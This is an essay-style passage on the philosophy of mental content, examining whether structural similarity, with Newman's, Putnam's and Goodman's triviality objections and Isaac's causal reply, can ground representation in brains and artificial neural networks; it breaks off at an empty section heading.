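# Objective similarity as a basis for mental content, in minds and in artificial neural networks

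## Mental content and similarity as shared structure

In the philosophy of mind, a theory of mental content explains how an inner state of a person, an animal or a machine comes to be about something outside it. One old answer is that the state stands for a thing because it is similar to that thing. Modern defenders of this answer look for similarity in structure, the way a street map shares a town's layout but not its materials. Some add that the similarity must be objective, meaning that it depends on facts about the two structures and what connects them, regardless of which comparison an observer finds interesting. The idea is also relevant to artificial neural networks, computer programs built from many simple connected units that learn from examples. Training gives these programs internal arrangements of numbers whose geometry sometimes resembles the layout of things in the world. Philosophers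 and computer scientists disagree about whether this resemblance makes the arrangements representations of those things.

### What a theory of content has to explain

*Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018) is about how the states that psychologists and neuroscientists study get their meaning. One of its examples is a person planning a dinner who thinks that each guest needs 150 grams of pasta. On the view Shea defends, this thought is a physical state of the cook's brain, yet it is about guests who have not arrived and pasta that is still in the packet. The physical state that represents something is called the vehicle, and it might be a pattern of firing neurons, a row of ink marks or a set of voltages in a computer. Its content is what it represents, and this determines when the vehicle is accurate. The cook's thought is accurate if each guest does need 150 grams. Shea calls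 the question of what gives a vehicle its content the "content question", and notes that it has no agreed answer.

The problem in its modern form goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, who identified this aboutness as a peculiar feature of thought. People can think about things that are far away, in the future or fictional, such as a mountain in Tibet, the death of the sun or Harry Potter. Ordinary physical relations are more limited, since nobody can trip over a stone that does not exist. Words are about things too, plausibly because of the thoughts they produce. The word "cat" is about cats because it makes people think about cats. As Shea points out, this explanation cannot work for thoughts themselves, because each thought would need further thoughts to give it meaning, without end. At some point content has to come from something that does not already have it.

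A theory that meets this demand has to assign specific contents. Psychologists disagree about whether the brain's mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another act, represent the other's goal or merely a pattern of movement. They could agree on all the causes and effects of the firing and still disagree about what it represents. The theory also has to allow for mistakes. Suppose a hiker at dusk sees a coiled rope, takes it for a snake and jumps back. The rope caused the hiker's state, but the state represented a snake, which is why jumping was a mistake. A state can also have content without being conscious. Shea observes that a pedestrian's brain keeps track of the path and of other people, and adjusts each step, largely without the pedestrian's awareness.

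In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin separates the content question from what he calls the status question. The status question is why a state represents anything at all, when most states, such as the temperature of a brick, do not. An answer to one need not answer the other. For example, a philosopher might hold that a state counts as a representation because of how the brain uses it, but that it represents a river rather than a road because of what it resembles.

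The target of a representation is the thing or domain that a person or system is using it to deal with on a given occasion. Facchin uses the word more loosely, for whatever a vehicle stands in for, but the narrower sense is worth keeping. A tourist who uses a map of Lyon in Marseille has a vehicle whose content is Lyon and whose target is Marseille, and gets lost because the two differ. Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, uses the distinction between content and target to explain error. He argues that shared structure fixes the content, while a causal or intentional mechanism fixes the target.

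### Causes, functions and likenesses

Theories of content fall into a few broad families. Causal, or informational, theories hold that a vehicle represents whatever reliably causes it or whatever it carries information about. They have dominated the subject for about half a century. Their natural examples are detectors, states that represent, if at all, by being reliably triggered by one kind of condition. Artiga's *Understanding Structural Representations* describes a simple one, a cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when there is ultrasound and so warns the cricket of a hunting bat.

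In functional theories, a state's content depends on the job it does. Some philosophers take this job to be the state's role in reasoning and in controlling behaviour. Others take it to be the purpose for which evolution, learning or a designer put the state in place, which explains how error is possible, since a state can fail to serve its purpose. Fred Dretske, whose work is the best known of the causal kind, added a function of this second kind. His favourite example was the thermostat, in which a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools until it closes a circuit and the furnace lights. The manufacturer built the strip into the switch because its bending indicates the temperature. In Dretske's view, this gives the strip the function of indicating temperature, and so it comes to represent temperature.

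Similarity theories hold that a vehicle represents what it resembles. O'Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?*, argues that Dretske's own example of a thermostat fits this view. The curvature of the thermostat's strip rises and falls with the air temperature, and O'Brien concludes that this match, rather than the causal link behind it, explains how the thermostat controls the furnace. His reason is that a strip that heated up but kept its shape would be useless despite its causal contact with the air, while a strip whose curvature matched the temperature without being caused by it would still work.

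This is a good argument against the idea that causal contact alone explains what the device does, but it proves less about similarity than O'Brien wants. A thermostat with one fixed setting doesn't need a strip that mirrors the whole range of temperatures. A disc that stays flat above 18 degrees and snaps into a curve below it would run the furnace just as well. The graded strip becomes useful when somebody turns the dial from 18 to 21, because its curvature differs in an orderly way at every temperature in between and the contact can be set anywhere along that range. Whether a device relies on structural similarity therefore depends on its task, and can differ even between two thermostats.

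### From copies to relations

On the simplest similarity theory, a thought is a copy. Aristotle compared perception to wax taking the shape of a seal without taking its metal. In the eighteenth century, David Hume held that ideas copy sensory impressions and differ from them only in force and liveliness. Jacobson, in *Representations in the History of Philosophy, and a bit about red pandas*, takes Hume to mean this literally, so that an idea of a triangle is itself triangular. She argues that this reading makes one of his more maligned arguments more plausible. Hume denied that anyone can have a purely abstract idea of a triangle. If the idea must have a triangle's shape, then an idea of triangles in general would need a shape whose angles were neither all equal nor unequal, and no such shape exists.

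Copying has a worse problem if thoughts are brain states, because looking at a tomato does not turn any part of the brain red and round. Robert Cummins, whom O'Brien quotes, described this as a dilemma for anyone who takes the mind to be physical, since getting redness and roundness into the mind would mean getting them into the brain. O'Brien calls this sharing of properties first-order resemblance. He accepts that it cannot be the general basis of mental content, although it explains a good deal about portraits and scale models.

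Second-order resemblance is a weaker requirement. The relations within one set of things must resemble the relations within another, but the things themselves need not be alike. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed it for mental representation in 1970. They wrote that the inner state for a square need not be square, but it should be more closely related to the inner state for a rectangle than to the one for a green flash. In a 1971 experiment discussed in *The Allegory of Isomorphism* (Isaac 2019), Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people two pictures and asked whether both depicted the same solid object, turned to different angles. The time people took to answer increased linearly with the angle between the two. A relation between angles in space thus matched a relation between durations in the subjects' heads, and nothing in their heads had to rotate. Isaac stresses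 that Shepard could establish this match without any theory of what the inner elements were. The result shows that some inner process takes time in proportion to the angle, but it does not describe the vehicle itself.

A likeness of this kind is useful because one can reason about the stand-in and apply the conclusions to the original, as when someone measures a distance on a map instead of walking it. Chris Swoyer, a philosopher who wrote a study of structural representation in 1991, called this surrogative reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* gives the example of a doctor who learns about a patient's bones by studying an X-ray. A system with a suitable inner stand-in could work out things about the world that it has never encountered directly, which is why shared structure attracts people who want to understand thinking and not just detection.

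### Structural correspondence defined

A relational structure is a set of elements together with specified relations among them. The towns of a country form one relational structure with the relation "is north of" and another with the relation "has a direct train to". A structural correspondence maps the elements of one relational structure to those of another so that relations in one match relations in the other.

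Artiga states the condition in a form that he takes from Shea's book. Let the vehicles be v₁, v₂ and so on, with a relation V among them, and let the things in the world be h₁, h₂ and so on, with a relation H. There is a structural correspondence if some function f maps the vehicles onto the things, so that each vehicle goes to one thing and no thing is left out, and if for every pair of vehicles

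V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

This means that two vehicles stand in the inner relation exactly when the things they map to stand in the outer one. The two relations, V and H, can be quite different. Facchin gives the example of a sea chart, where darker blue can match deeper water.

A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves structure but may send several elements to one. An isomorphism is one-to-one, leaves nothing out on either side, and preserves structure in both directions, so the two structures are the same as far as the chosen relations go. Philosophers of mind have often spoken of isomorphism, but O'Brien thinks the correspondences relevant to representation will generally be weaker. That seems right, because brains are noisy and two slightly different patterns of firing may well stand for the same thing.

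Some authors require less than the full "if and only if". O'Brien and Facchin both require only that when the relation holds between two vehicles, the matching relation holds between the corresponding things. Artiga's own informal wording, just before the formula, is also one-way. The psychologist Charles Gallistel's 1990 definition, which Heemskerk and Piccinini quote in *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, runs in the opposite direction and requires every relation between things in the world to have a counterpart among the vehicles. The difference matters in extreme cases. If no two vehicles stand in the relation V, O'Brien's and Facchin's condition holds automatically, since no pair exists that could break it, and the vehicles reflect nothing about H. If V holds between every vehicle and every other, Gallistel's condition holds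 automatically, and the vehicles again reflect nothing about H. The two-way condition rules out both cases unless H likewise holds between no pair or every pair.

Heemskerk and Piccinini note that Shea, in the 2024 book *Concepts at the Interface*, also requires the relation among the vehicles to represent the relation among the things, as the closeness of contour lines on a map represents the steepness of a slope. A matching pattern that represents nothing would meet Gallistel's definition but not Shea's. In what follows, "structural correspondence" means only a mapping, whether or not it has anything to do with representation.

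### A worked example

Suppose a device has three internal values, 2, 5 and 9, which stand for air temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius. Let V be "is greater than" and H be "is warmer than". Then 5 is greater than 2, and 20 degrees is warmer than 10. Likewise, 9 is greater than both 2 and 5, and 40 degrees is warmer than both 10 and 20. If any pair is reversed, both relations are false. The two-way condition therefore holds for every pair, so the values have the same order as the temperatures they stand for.

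The device's values also preserve the order of the gaps between temperatures. The steps inside the device are 3 (from 2 to 5) and 4 (from 5 to 9), and the steps outside are 10 and 20 degrees, so the larger inner step corresponds to the larger outer one. But the values don't preserve the ratio of the gaps, which is 3 to 4 inside and 1 to 2 outside. They are therefore enough for detecting whether the air has grown warmer, but not for comparing how fast it warmed in the first and second hours. The device would treat the second rise as a third larger than the first, when it was in fact twice as large. Values of 2, 5 and 11 would have preserved the ratio as well.

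The ratio of the gaps is a fact about the temperatures and doesn't depend on the Celsius scale. In Fahrenheit the same three readings are 50, 68 and 104, with gaps of 18 and 36, so the ratio is still 1 to 2. But "40 is twice 20" is true only of the Celsius numbers, and a device whose values preserved that relation would be matching a human convention. Anyone who wants similarity to be objective has to check whether the relations being preserved depend on the choice of scale.

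Whether the correspondence survives noise also depends on the relation. If the device sometimes settles on 3 instead of 2 when the air is at 10 degrees, the correspondence breaks with "is greater than" as the inner relation, because 3 is greater than 2 but 10 degrees is not warmer than 10 degrees. The correspondence returns if the inner relation is changed to "exceeds by at least 2", even though the numbers inside the device stay the same. The values 2 and 3 no longer stand in the relation to each other, and every other pair comes out as before. Because 2 and 3 both map to 10 degrees, the correspondence is a homomorphism but not an isomorphism.

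A claim that two things are similar in structure means nothing until someone names the relations being compared. Isaac gives an example from mathematics. The whole numbers and the fractions can be paired off one by one with none left over, so they are isomorphic in set theory, where only the number of elements matters. But no pairing can preserve their order, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions, while there is no whole number between 2 and 3. The question of whether the two are isomorphic "in general" therefore has no answer. The same is true of maps. A gradual change of colour on a contour map can represent a gradual change of height, but colour on an underground railway map only distinguishes the lines, so it would be a mistake to ask whether the red line is somehow closer to the orange line than to the blue.

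Artiga reports that Gallistel put the numbers on football shirts at the bottom of this scale. They preserve only the relation of sameness. If the player who scored and the player who committed the foul have the same number, they are the same person. Adding two shirt numbers or comparing their size gives no information about the players.

Once the relations and the mapping are specified, whether the correspondence holds is a matter of fact that does not depend on the observer. But observers choose the relations, and there are so many to choose from that some correspondence is easy to find.

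### Activation space

In an artificial neural network, the candidate vehicles are patterns of activity. Such a network is usually arranged in layers of units. When the network receives an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, each unit takes on a number, its activation, which depends on the input and on the connection strengths set by training. A layer of 1,000 units therefore responds to each input with an ordered list of 1,000 numbers, called a vector. Just as two numbers can fix a point on a sheet of paper and three can fix a point in a room, 1,000 numbers fix a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Distances and angles in this space follow from the same formulas as on paper. The points of a layer's activation space are all the patterns of activity that the layer could have.

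A layer of two units can show how this connects with structural correspondence. Suppose it responds to a red patch with the activations (0.9, 0.3), to an orange patch with (0.9, 0.1) and to a blue patch with (0.1, 0.9). The distance from red to orange is 0.2, from red to blue 1.0, and from orange to blue about 1.13. The inner relation is "x is nearer to y than to z", and the outer one is "x looks more like y than like z". These relations link three items, whereas the earlier ones linked two, but the same definition applies. Red is nearer to orange than to blue and also looks more like orange. Blue is nearer to red than to orange and, to most people, looks more like red. The correspondence therefore holds, although no unit in the layer has a colour.

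Facchin distinguishes what he calls structural spaces from ordinary maps. A map is a single vehicle whose parts stand in relations that match relations in the territory. In a structural space, each vehicle is a whole state of the system, and the similarity holds between the entire set of possible states and a set of things. A thermometer is the simplest case, since the order of its possible readings matches the order of the temperatures. Gerard O'Brien and Jonathan Opie, and separately Paul Churchland, located the similarity that matters for neural networks in spaces of this kind. Heemskerk and Piccinini similarly describe the brain's simulation of sights and movements as travel along a path through a high-dimensional space, where closer points represent more similar things. On any such view, the point (0.9, 0.3) resembles nothing in particular when taken alone, and any connection it has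 to red comes from its position among the other points.

More than one relation in an activation space could supply the shared structure. Distance is the obvious one, but researchers also look at the angle between two vectors, whether one point lies between two others, and whether the step from one point to a second is parallel to the step from a third to a fourth. These relations can give different results. For example, doubling both activations for the red patch, to (1.8, 0.6), leaves the vector's direction unchanged but moves the point by about 0.95, nearly the original distance between red and blue.

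## Why shared structure alone represents nothing in particular

The best-known objection to similarity theories of content is the triviality objection. Because we are free to choose among relations, we can find a correspondence between any vehicle and almost everything. A separate objection is that similarity always holds in both directions, but representation does not. A portrait represents its sitter, but the sitter does not represent the portrait. A reply to one objection may not answer the other.

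### Any two things are alike in some respect

Nelson Goodman attacked the notion of similarity in his 1970 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity". If two things are similar whenever they share at least one property, then everything is similar to everything, because any two things share something. A teapot and Jupiter, for example, are both heavier than a feather. Requiring similar things to share every property would mean that nothing is similar to anything else. Counting shared properties seems a sensible compromise, since it would make a teapot more like a kettle than like Jupiter if it has more properties in common with the kettle.

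Goodman rules out the compromise by counting shared properties. He treats a property as a class of things (being red is belonging to the class of red things) and counts every class as a property. In a world of three objects, any two belong together to exactly two classes, the class of just those two and the class of all three. Every pair therefore shares two properties, and no pair is more alike than any other. With n objects, each pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties (256 for ten objects), because each of the other n − 2 objects can be either in the class or out of it. Quine (1969) had already noticed that any two things belong together to countless sets, so comparing numbers of shared properties is pointless until we settle what counts as a property.

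Counting only the important properties does not solve the problem, because importance changes with the comparison. Goodman gives the example of suitcases at an airport desk. A bystander may group them by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. He finds the same problem with musical pitch, even though it is a simple quality that should have a fixed place in an order. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D beside it than to the C an octave higher, but the two Cs are the same note, and many listeners would call them more alike.

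One could avoid the trouble by always naming the respect in which two things are alike. Goodman thinks this makes similarity superfluous, since calling two things similar in being red only means that both are red. He is right about shared properties, but his objection works less well against second-order resemblance. If certain firing rates match certain temperatures in their order, more is true than that both have an order. Each rate is paired with a temperature, and the match fails if a single pair is out of place.

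### Measuring similarity by features and by distance

Two later accounts make similarity precise enough to survive most of this. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1977 that people compare things by their features. Let A be the set of features that someone attributes to a, and B the set that they attribute to b. The similarity of a to b is then

s(a, b) = θ f(A and B) − α f(A only) − β f(B only).

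Here f measures how much a set of features stands out, and the weights θ, α and β depend on the task. The formula allows similarity to be asymmetric, as it is in people's judgements. In experiments, people typically rate North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that someone knows four features of North Korea and eight of China, with three in common, and that each feature adds 1 to f. If θ is 1, α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.2, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 3 − 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = −1.2.

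In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors kept the older idea that similarity is closeness in a space but dropped the assumption that one space serves for every comparison. Colour has one space and taste another, and the situation determines which spaces matter and how much weight each dimension gets. On his account, natural properties are convex regions, so anything on a straight line between two members is also a member. If two shades are red, so is every shade between them. An arbitrary class, such as scarlet together with one particular green, fails this test, so it no longer adds to the count of shared properties.

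These accounts answer Goodman's suggestion that similarity is too slippery for serious use. The pilot and the passenger can judge the suitcases differently because they weight features differently or use different spaces. But this isn't enough for a theory of content, because somebody has to supply the features and weights, or pick out the spaces. In Tversky's experiments, that was a person with interests and purposes. Those purposes already have content, so a theory of content can't start from them. Agreeing on how similar two things are also doesn't settle whether either represents the other, since two peas from the same pod are very similar but neither is about the other.

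### Newman's argument against Russell

The triviality objection is most precise when it concerns structure itself. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that people can infer the structure of the unperceived physical world from their perceptions, but not its intrinsic qualities. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that if this were so, people would know almost nothing about that world.

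1. Two systems have the same structure if they are isomorphic, with a relation R in the first matching a relation S in the second. A group of people, some of whom know each other, has the same structure as a set of dots in which a line joins the dots of those who are acquainted.
2. The nature of R and S makes no difference. Acquaintance is nothing like a pencil line. All that counts is which members each relation connects, so a relation amounts to a list of pairs.
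3. For any collection of objects, there is a list of pairs with any pattern that the number of objects allows.
4. Every collection of the right size therefore has any given structure W with respect to some relation.
5. To learn only that the world has structure W, under some relation or other, is to learn nothing except how many things it contains.

Russell called his relation "causal continuity", but Newman pointed out that the name didn't help. Either it just meant "whatever relation has structure W", or Russell knew something about the relation beyond its structure, which his own theory ruled out.

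Newman also considered the reply that only "real" relations count, and that a bare list of pairs is a "fictitious" relation because the pairs have nothing in common except being on the list. He imagined four events called a, α, β and γ, and a list that connects a with each of the other three and makes no other connections. The real relation "has a name from a different alphabet" connects the same events, because a is a Roman letter and the rest are Greek. This relation is trivial but not fictitious, so a defender of the reply must say that only *important* relations count. Since nothing is known about these relations except what they connect, Newman could see no way to compare their importance, and he thought it absurd to make importance a basic quality of the world.

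In a letter of April 1928, transcribed in Grattan-Guinness (2012), *Logic, Topology and Physics*, Russell accepted that his statements were "either false or trivial", but added that he had never really meant them. He had always assumed that "co-punctuality", the overlapping of events in a common region, could hold between perceived and unperceived events, and that people could perceive this relation for themselves. Co-punctuality helps only because someone knows it directly, as a particular relation, and not just by its pattern. Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the published letter lacks a crucial "not", which affects how we should understand Russell's view of the challenge.

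### Three neurons and 512 relations

Newman was writing about knowledge, but his argument also applies to content if we replace perceptions with vehicles. Suppose three neurons, v₁, v₂ and v₃, fire at 30, 20 and 10 spikes a second. Let V be the relation "fires faster than", which holds for three ordered pairs: (v₁, v₂), (v₁, v₃) and (v₂, v₃). Suppose also that the objects in the outside world are a teapot, a piano and a lighthouse.

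Three objects form nine ordered pairs, counting the pairs of an object with itself. A relation, understood as a list, either includes or omits each pair, so there are 2⁹ = 512 relations on these three objects. One of them is H, the list (teapot, piano), (teapot, lighthouse), (piano, lighthouse). If we assign v₁ to the teapot, v₂ to the piano and v₃ to the lighthouse, two neurons stand in V exactly when their objects stand in H, so the two-way condition for a structural correspondence holds. There are six ways of assigning the three neurons to the three objects, and each has a list that works equally well. The same procedure works for any of the 512 possible relations among the neurons, not only V. The firing rates therefore correspond to the teapot, the piano and the lighthouse in six ways, and to any other three things in six ways as well.

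The number of objects is hardly a restriction, because we can divide a single object, such as a teapot, into thirty parts if we need thirty elements.

The trick was to choose H last. If someone decides beforehand that the outer relation is "is heavier than", only one of the six assignments works, which sends v₁ to the lighthouse, v₂ to the piano and v₃ to the teapot. If the assignment is settled beforehand too, the correspondence becomes an ordinary factual claim. An assignment picked at random has one chance in six of preserving the order, and with ten neurons and ten objects the chance is one in 3,628,800. So it would be wrong to conclude that every claim of shared structure is empty. What Newman's argument shows is that the claim gets its substance from the choice of relation and assignment, and shared structure cannot make that choice. (In the high-dimensional spaces of neural networks,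 chance can also produce weaker kinds of likeness.)

### Putnam on theories and on computers

The philosopher Hilary Putnam extended the argument in two directions, both of which Isaac discusses. In 1980 he applied it to language. In logic, a model of a theory assigns things to the theory's words in a way that makes all its sentences true. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem concerns theories in which "all" and "some" range over objects but not properties. If such a theory has an infinite model, it also has models of other infinite sizes. Putnam concluded that even a complete and true theory does not determine what its words are about.

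The sentence "Lyon is north of Marseille" stays true if "Lyon" names Marseille, "Marseille" names Lyon, and "is north of" means "is south of". With matching changes to the rest of the vocabulary, every other true sentence about the two cities also stays true, though each name now refers to the wrong city. Adding more true sentences doesn't settle which city each name refers to, because those sentences can be reinterpreted in the same way.

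Putnam's 1988 argument concerns finite automata, which are abstract computing machines with a limited number of states and a rule for passing from one to the next. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, so that a four-minute run goes A, B, A, B. A rock warming steadily in the morning sun is in a different physical condition each minute, first r₁, then r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define A as "in r₁ or r₃" and B as "in r₂ or r₄", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. Putnam argued that every physical system runs every finite automaton in this sense. If so, we can't explain why a brain thinks by saying that its states correspond to the steps of some program, since the rock's states do too.

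The rock example covers only a single run. A computer that really ran the program would also have behaved correctly if started in B, but the definitions of A and B give no reason to expect this of the rock. A correspondence is much harder to find if it must also cover what the system would do under other conditions. Even such a correspondence does not determine what the system represents, because two computers can run the same program while one processes data about wages and the other data about rainfall.

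### Natural relations

In 1984 David Lewis replied that Putnam's formal reasoning was correct but relied on treating all relations as equal. As Isaac reports, Lewis held that some relations are natural, in that they mark real divisions in the world, and that only these are eligible to be what words and thoughts stand for. A difference in mass is a natural relation, while the list that pairs the teapot with the piano is not. In 1980 Merrill had already called the privileged relations "objective" and shown that adding them to model theory blocks Putnam's proof. Lewis in effect accepts an idea that Newman had dismissed, that importance might be a basic feature of the world.

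Lewis's reply suits anyone who wants similarity to be objective, since no observer decides which relations are natural. It also rules out most of the 512 relations. But a teapot, a piano and a lighthouse differ in weight, height, age and temperature, and the three firing rates can match the order of any of these. Naturalness also doesn't determine which objects the firing rates represent. Firing rates that match the order of these three weights also match the order of the weights of any three boulders or planets. A theory of content has to explain why the neurons are about this teapot, but the teapot is no more natural than the countless other things that have a weight.

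Another difficulty is that people easily think about relations far removed from physics, such as which of two flats costs more or who is whose cousin. If a thought is about the most natural relation that fits its structure, a thought about prices could turn out to be about something more fundamental that happens to have the same order. Lewis's followers speak of "reference magnetism", as though natural relations attracted thoughts, but the term names the connection between a thought and its object without explaining it.

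### Structure specified beforehand

Isaac thinks the triviality objection confuses claims about things with claims about models of them. When psychologists say that an inner state is isomorphic to something in the world, they mean that the two share some structure and that there is a reason to expect this, such as a mechanism that produces the match. They may also build a mathematical model of each and prove that the models are isomorphic. In Isaac's view, Putnam invents a model of the rock with the states he wants and then treats the model's structure as a fact about the rock.

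On this view, people have to name the relations before they look for a match. Someone could define a new order for the fractions that matched the order of the whole numbers, but as Isaac says, this would ignore the question.

His main scientific example is the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s. They knew the wiring from the eye carried some structure of the scene into the cortex, and they took each cell's firing rate to be an element of the vehicle. They did not know which elements of the scene the cells matched. Spots of light and dark had no effect, but when a slide went too far into the projector, a line moved across the cat's field of view and a cell fired. The cells were responding to moving edges at particular angles. Hubel and Wiesel had to find this feature among those that could affect the cell through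 the eye, and could not make one up to fit the firing, as Putnam did for the rock.

This is a convincing account of what scientists mean, and it shows that Newman's and Putnam's examples are poor models of research in psychology. It is less satisfying as an account of where content comes from. Isaac says that relations are eligible because the people making the comparison have already accepted them as candidates, not because they have special standing in nature. The similarity is then objective only once those people have made their choice. For mental representations, he adds, physiology, ecology and evolution restrict the candidates, and these constraints don't depend on anyone's choice. But then the constraints exclude the teapot, rather than the shared structure. Hubel and Wiesel's evidence supports the same conclusion, because they connected the cell with edges by observing that it fired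 when an edge appeared, which is how a detector behaves.

### Why the sitter does not represent the portrait

Even if the relations and the assignment are settled, so that vehicle and object really are similar, the direction objection still applies. *Similarity and Scientific Representation* (Toon 2012) starts from the simplest similarity view of scientific models, that a model represents a target if and only if it is similar to it. Similarity is symmetric (if a is similar to b, then b is similar to a) and reflexive (everything is similar to itself), but representation is generally neither. The metal model of DNA that Francis Crick and James Watson built represents the molecule, but the molecule does not represent the model. The original model also does not represent its reconstruction in London's Science Museum, although the reconstruction resembles it far more closely than any molecule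 does. In the plainest case, from Goodman, one ten-cent coin is not a picture of another.

Tversky's finding that similarity judgements can be asymmetric does not explain why representation runs in one direction. People rate North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea, but North Korea would not represent China whatever the ratings were. The asymmetry is also in people's judgements rather than in the two countries.

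Another proposed solution is to replace similarity with homomorphism. According to Poznic (2016), in *Representation and Similarity*, Bartels argues that homomorphism is neither symmetric nor reflexive and so avoids the problem. Bartels is right that it is not symmetric, since four inner values can map onto three temperatures, but no function maps three temperatures onto four values. However, homomorphism is reflexive, because the mapping that sends every element to itself always preserves structure. The asymmetry also depends on which side has more elements. A sketch map that shows a whole village as one dot has fewer elements than the countryside it represents, so the many-to-one mapping runs from the countryside to the map. In the temperature device, it runs from the vehicle to what is represented. A rule that used the direction of the mapping to decide which side represents the other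 would therefore get one of these cases wrong.

### Suárez's objections

Goodman was writing mainly about pictures and words. Mauricio Suárez, a philosopher of science, raised similar objections to similarity theories of scientific models. *The Pragmatics of Scientific Representation* (Suárez, 2002) separates the means of representation from its constituents, and he developed this distinction in a 2003 paper. The means, as Poznic quotes the later paper, is whatever relation someone is actively considering when they reason about one thing to learn about another. The constituent is the relation that is necessary and sufficient for one thing to represent the other. Suárez accepts that similarity and isomorphism are often the means, but denies that either is the constituent.

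The coins and the DNA models already show that similarity is not sufficient. Suárez adds a case of mistaken identity, in which someone whose friend has dressed up as Pope Innocent X sees Velázquez's portrait of the pope and takes it for a portrait of the friend. The painting closely resembles the friend, but it still represents the pope. Suárez uses Picasso's *Guernica* to argue that similarity is not necessary either. The painting contains shapes that resemble a bull and a horse, but it represents the bombing of a Basque town, which it hardly resembles. He also argues that no one relation covers every case, because a scale model of a bridge works by similarity, a graph of the bridge works by isomorphism, and other representations depend on convention.

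Poznic is not persuaded by the argument from variety. A graph that preserves the bridge's proportions is similar to the bridge in its proportions, so a broad similarity view can cover both cases. He thinks a vehicle may still have to resemble its target in relevant respects and to a specific degree. But the appeal to relevance raises Goodman's complaint about importance again, and defenders of such a view would need to specify what makes a respect relevant before anyone could test the view on *Guernica*.

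### What carries over to minds

Suárez wrote about models that scientists build, and some of his objections apply better than others to vehicles that nobody built to represent anything. His objection to sufficiency applies fully. When two people look down the same street, the patterns in their visual systems almost certainly resemble each other more than either resembles the street, yet neither person's brain represents the other's. Two copies of one artificial neural network, given the same photographs, have exactly the same activation space, but neither copy represents the other. The portrait of the pope also has a counterpart in inner states, which can match the wrong thing better than the thing they are about.

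Much of the case against similarity as a necessary condition for representation does not carry over to minds. *Guernica* represents the bombing partly because of its title and what Picasso and his public knew, and a pattern of firing has no title. The argument from variety refutes the view that all representation rests on similarity, but a theorist of mind can claim that only some does. On this view, the cricket's ultrasound cell represents by detection, and a rat's inner layout of a maze represents by its structure. Objects that do not exist are a harder problem, because it is unclear how a model could resemble nothing. Toon notes that nineteenth-century physicists built mechanical models of the ether, which turned out not to exist. The same problem arises for a hallucination or a child's idea of a dragon.

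Minds and models differ most in how the standard fix for similarity accounts applies to them. Toon considers adding that a model must also denote its target, perhaps because its makers intend it to. This gives the relation a direction, and it explains why a portrait of Jack that looks just as much like his twin John is still a portrait of Jack. It doesn't give a sufficient condition, because the word "worm" denotes worms and resembles them in some respects, such as being smaller than a house, but isn't a model of them. For models, though, intention does settle which of several similar things is the target. *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation* (Chakravartty 2010) contrasts theories that emphasise objective relations such as similarity with theories that emphasise cognitive activity. A philosopher of science can combine the two and appeal to the scientist's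 mind to explain what similarity can't.

Toon calls an account of this kind derivative because it explains how models represent by appeal to minds that already do. He leaves the question of how minds represent to philosophers of mind. They can't answer it by appealing to further intentions, because those intentions would need content of their own, which starts the regress that Shea describes. Suárez holds that scientific representation is essentially intentional, and his view would have the same limit if extended to the brain. In a brain or a neural network, the direction of representation has to come from something that needs no interpreter, such as the causes that produced the vehicle or the way the system uses it.

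## Similarity produced by a causal process

The firing rates of three neurons can have the same order as the weights of any three objects, but only a few things ever affect those neurons. Isaac (2013), in *Objective Similarity and Mental Representation*, builds a theory of representation on this difference. He starts from the fact that philosophers had mostly given up on the idea that similarity plays a part in representation, while psychologists kept using similarities between inner states and the world to explain how those states guide behaviour. Isaac wants to show that the psychologists were justified, at least for natural systems such as brains.

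Isaac holds that two structures are similar when a suitable homomorphism exists between them, and he counts only homomorphisms that causal processes induce. He argues that this restriction keeps similarity from being trivial, because causal structure favours some correspondences over the countless others (he calls this "bias"). He argues that it also gives the relation a direction, which representation needs and similarity alone doesn't supply.

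### How a cause picks out a correspondence

There is more than one way to make this precise. On a simple reconstruction, which is not Isaac's own wording, a causal process p links each thing w in some part of the world to an inner element p(w). The process induces a homomorphism if, for every pair of things it acts on,

H(w₁, w₂) if and only if V(p(w₁), p(w₂)),

and if this would still hold when conditions changed. The condition is the familiar two-way one, but the mapping now runs from the world to the vehicles, because that is the way the causes run. It can send several things to one vehicle. A kitchen scale that shows whole grams gives the same reading for 200.1 and 200.3 grams.

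Suppose each of the three neurons that matched a teapot, a piano and a lighthouse in six ways ends in a different finger and fires faster as that finger warms up. The wiring then determines which neuron corresponds to which finger. If someone dips the warmest finger in cold water, its neuron fires more slowly, and the order of the rates changes along with the order of the temperatures. Heating the teapot doesn't affect the rates, so the teapot is no longer a candidate for what the neurons represent.

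Requiring a causal process also gives representation the right direction. The neurons represent the warmth of the fingers, and not the reverse, because the warmth makes the neurons fire faster. Two people who look down the same street do not represent each other, because the street caused the patterns in both their visual systems and neither pattern caused the other.

Causal connections do more to determine which things correspond than which relations correspond. Let V′ be the relation that holds between two neurons when one fires an even number of spikes in a second and the other an odd number. Let H′ be the relation that holds between two fingers when one has a temperature that produces an even count and the other a temperature that produces an odd count. The nerves induce a correspondence between V′ and H′ just as they induce one between "fires faster than" and "is warmer than". This is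 Newman's trick with the assignment held fixed. Isaac's restriction still prevents the trick from matching the neurons to the teapot, but the word "suitable" in his definition has to exclude H′. The natural reason for excluding it is that cells further along the pathway respond to how fast a neuron fires and not to whether the count is even, but that reason depends on how the brain uses the vehicle rather than on what caused it.

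### Goodman and van Fraassen

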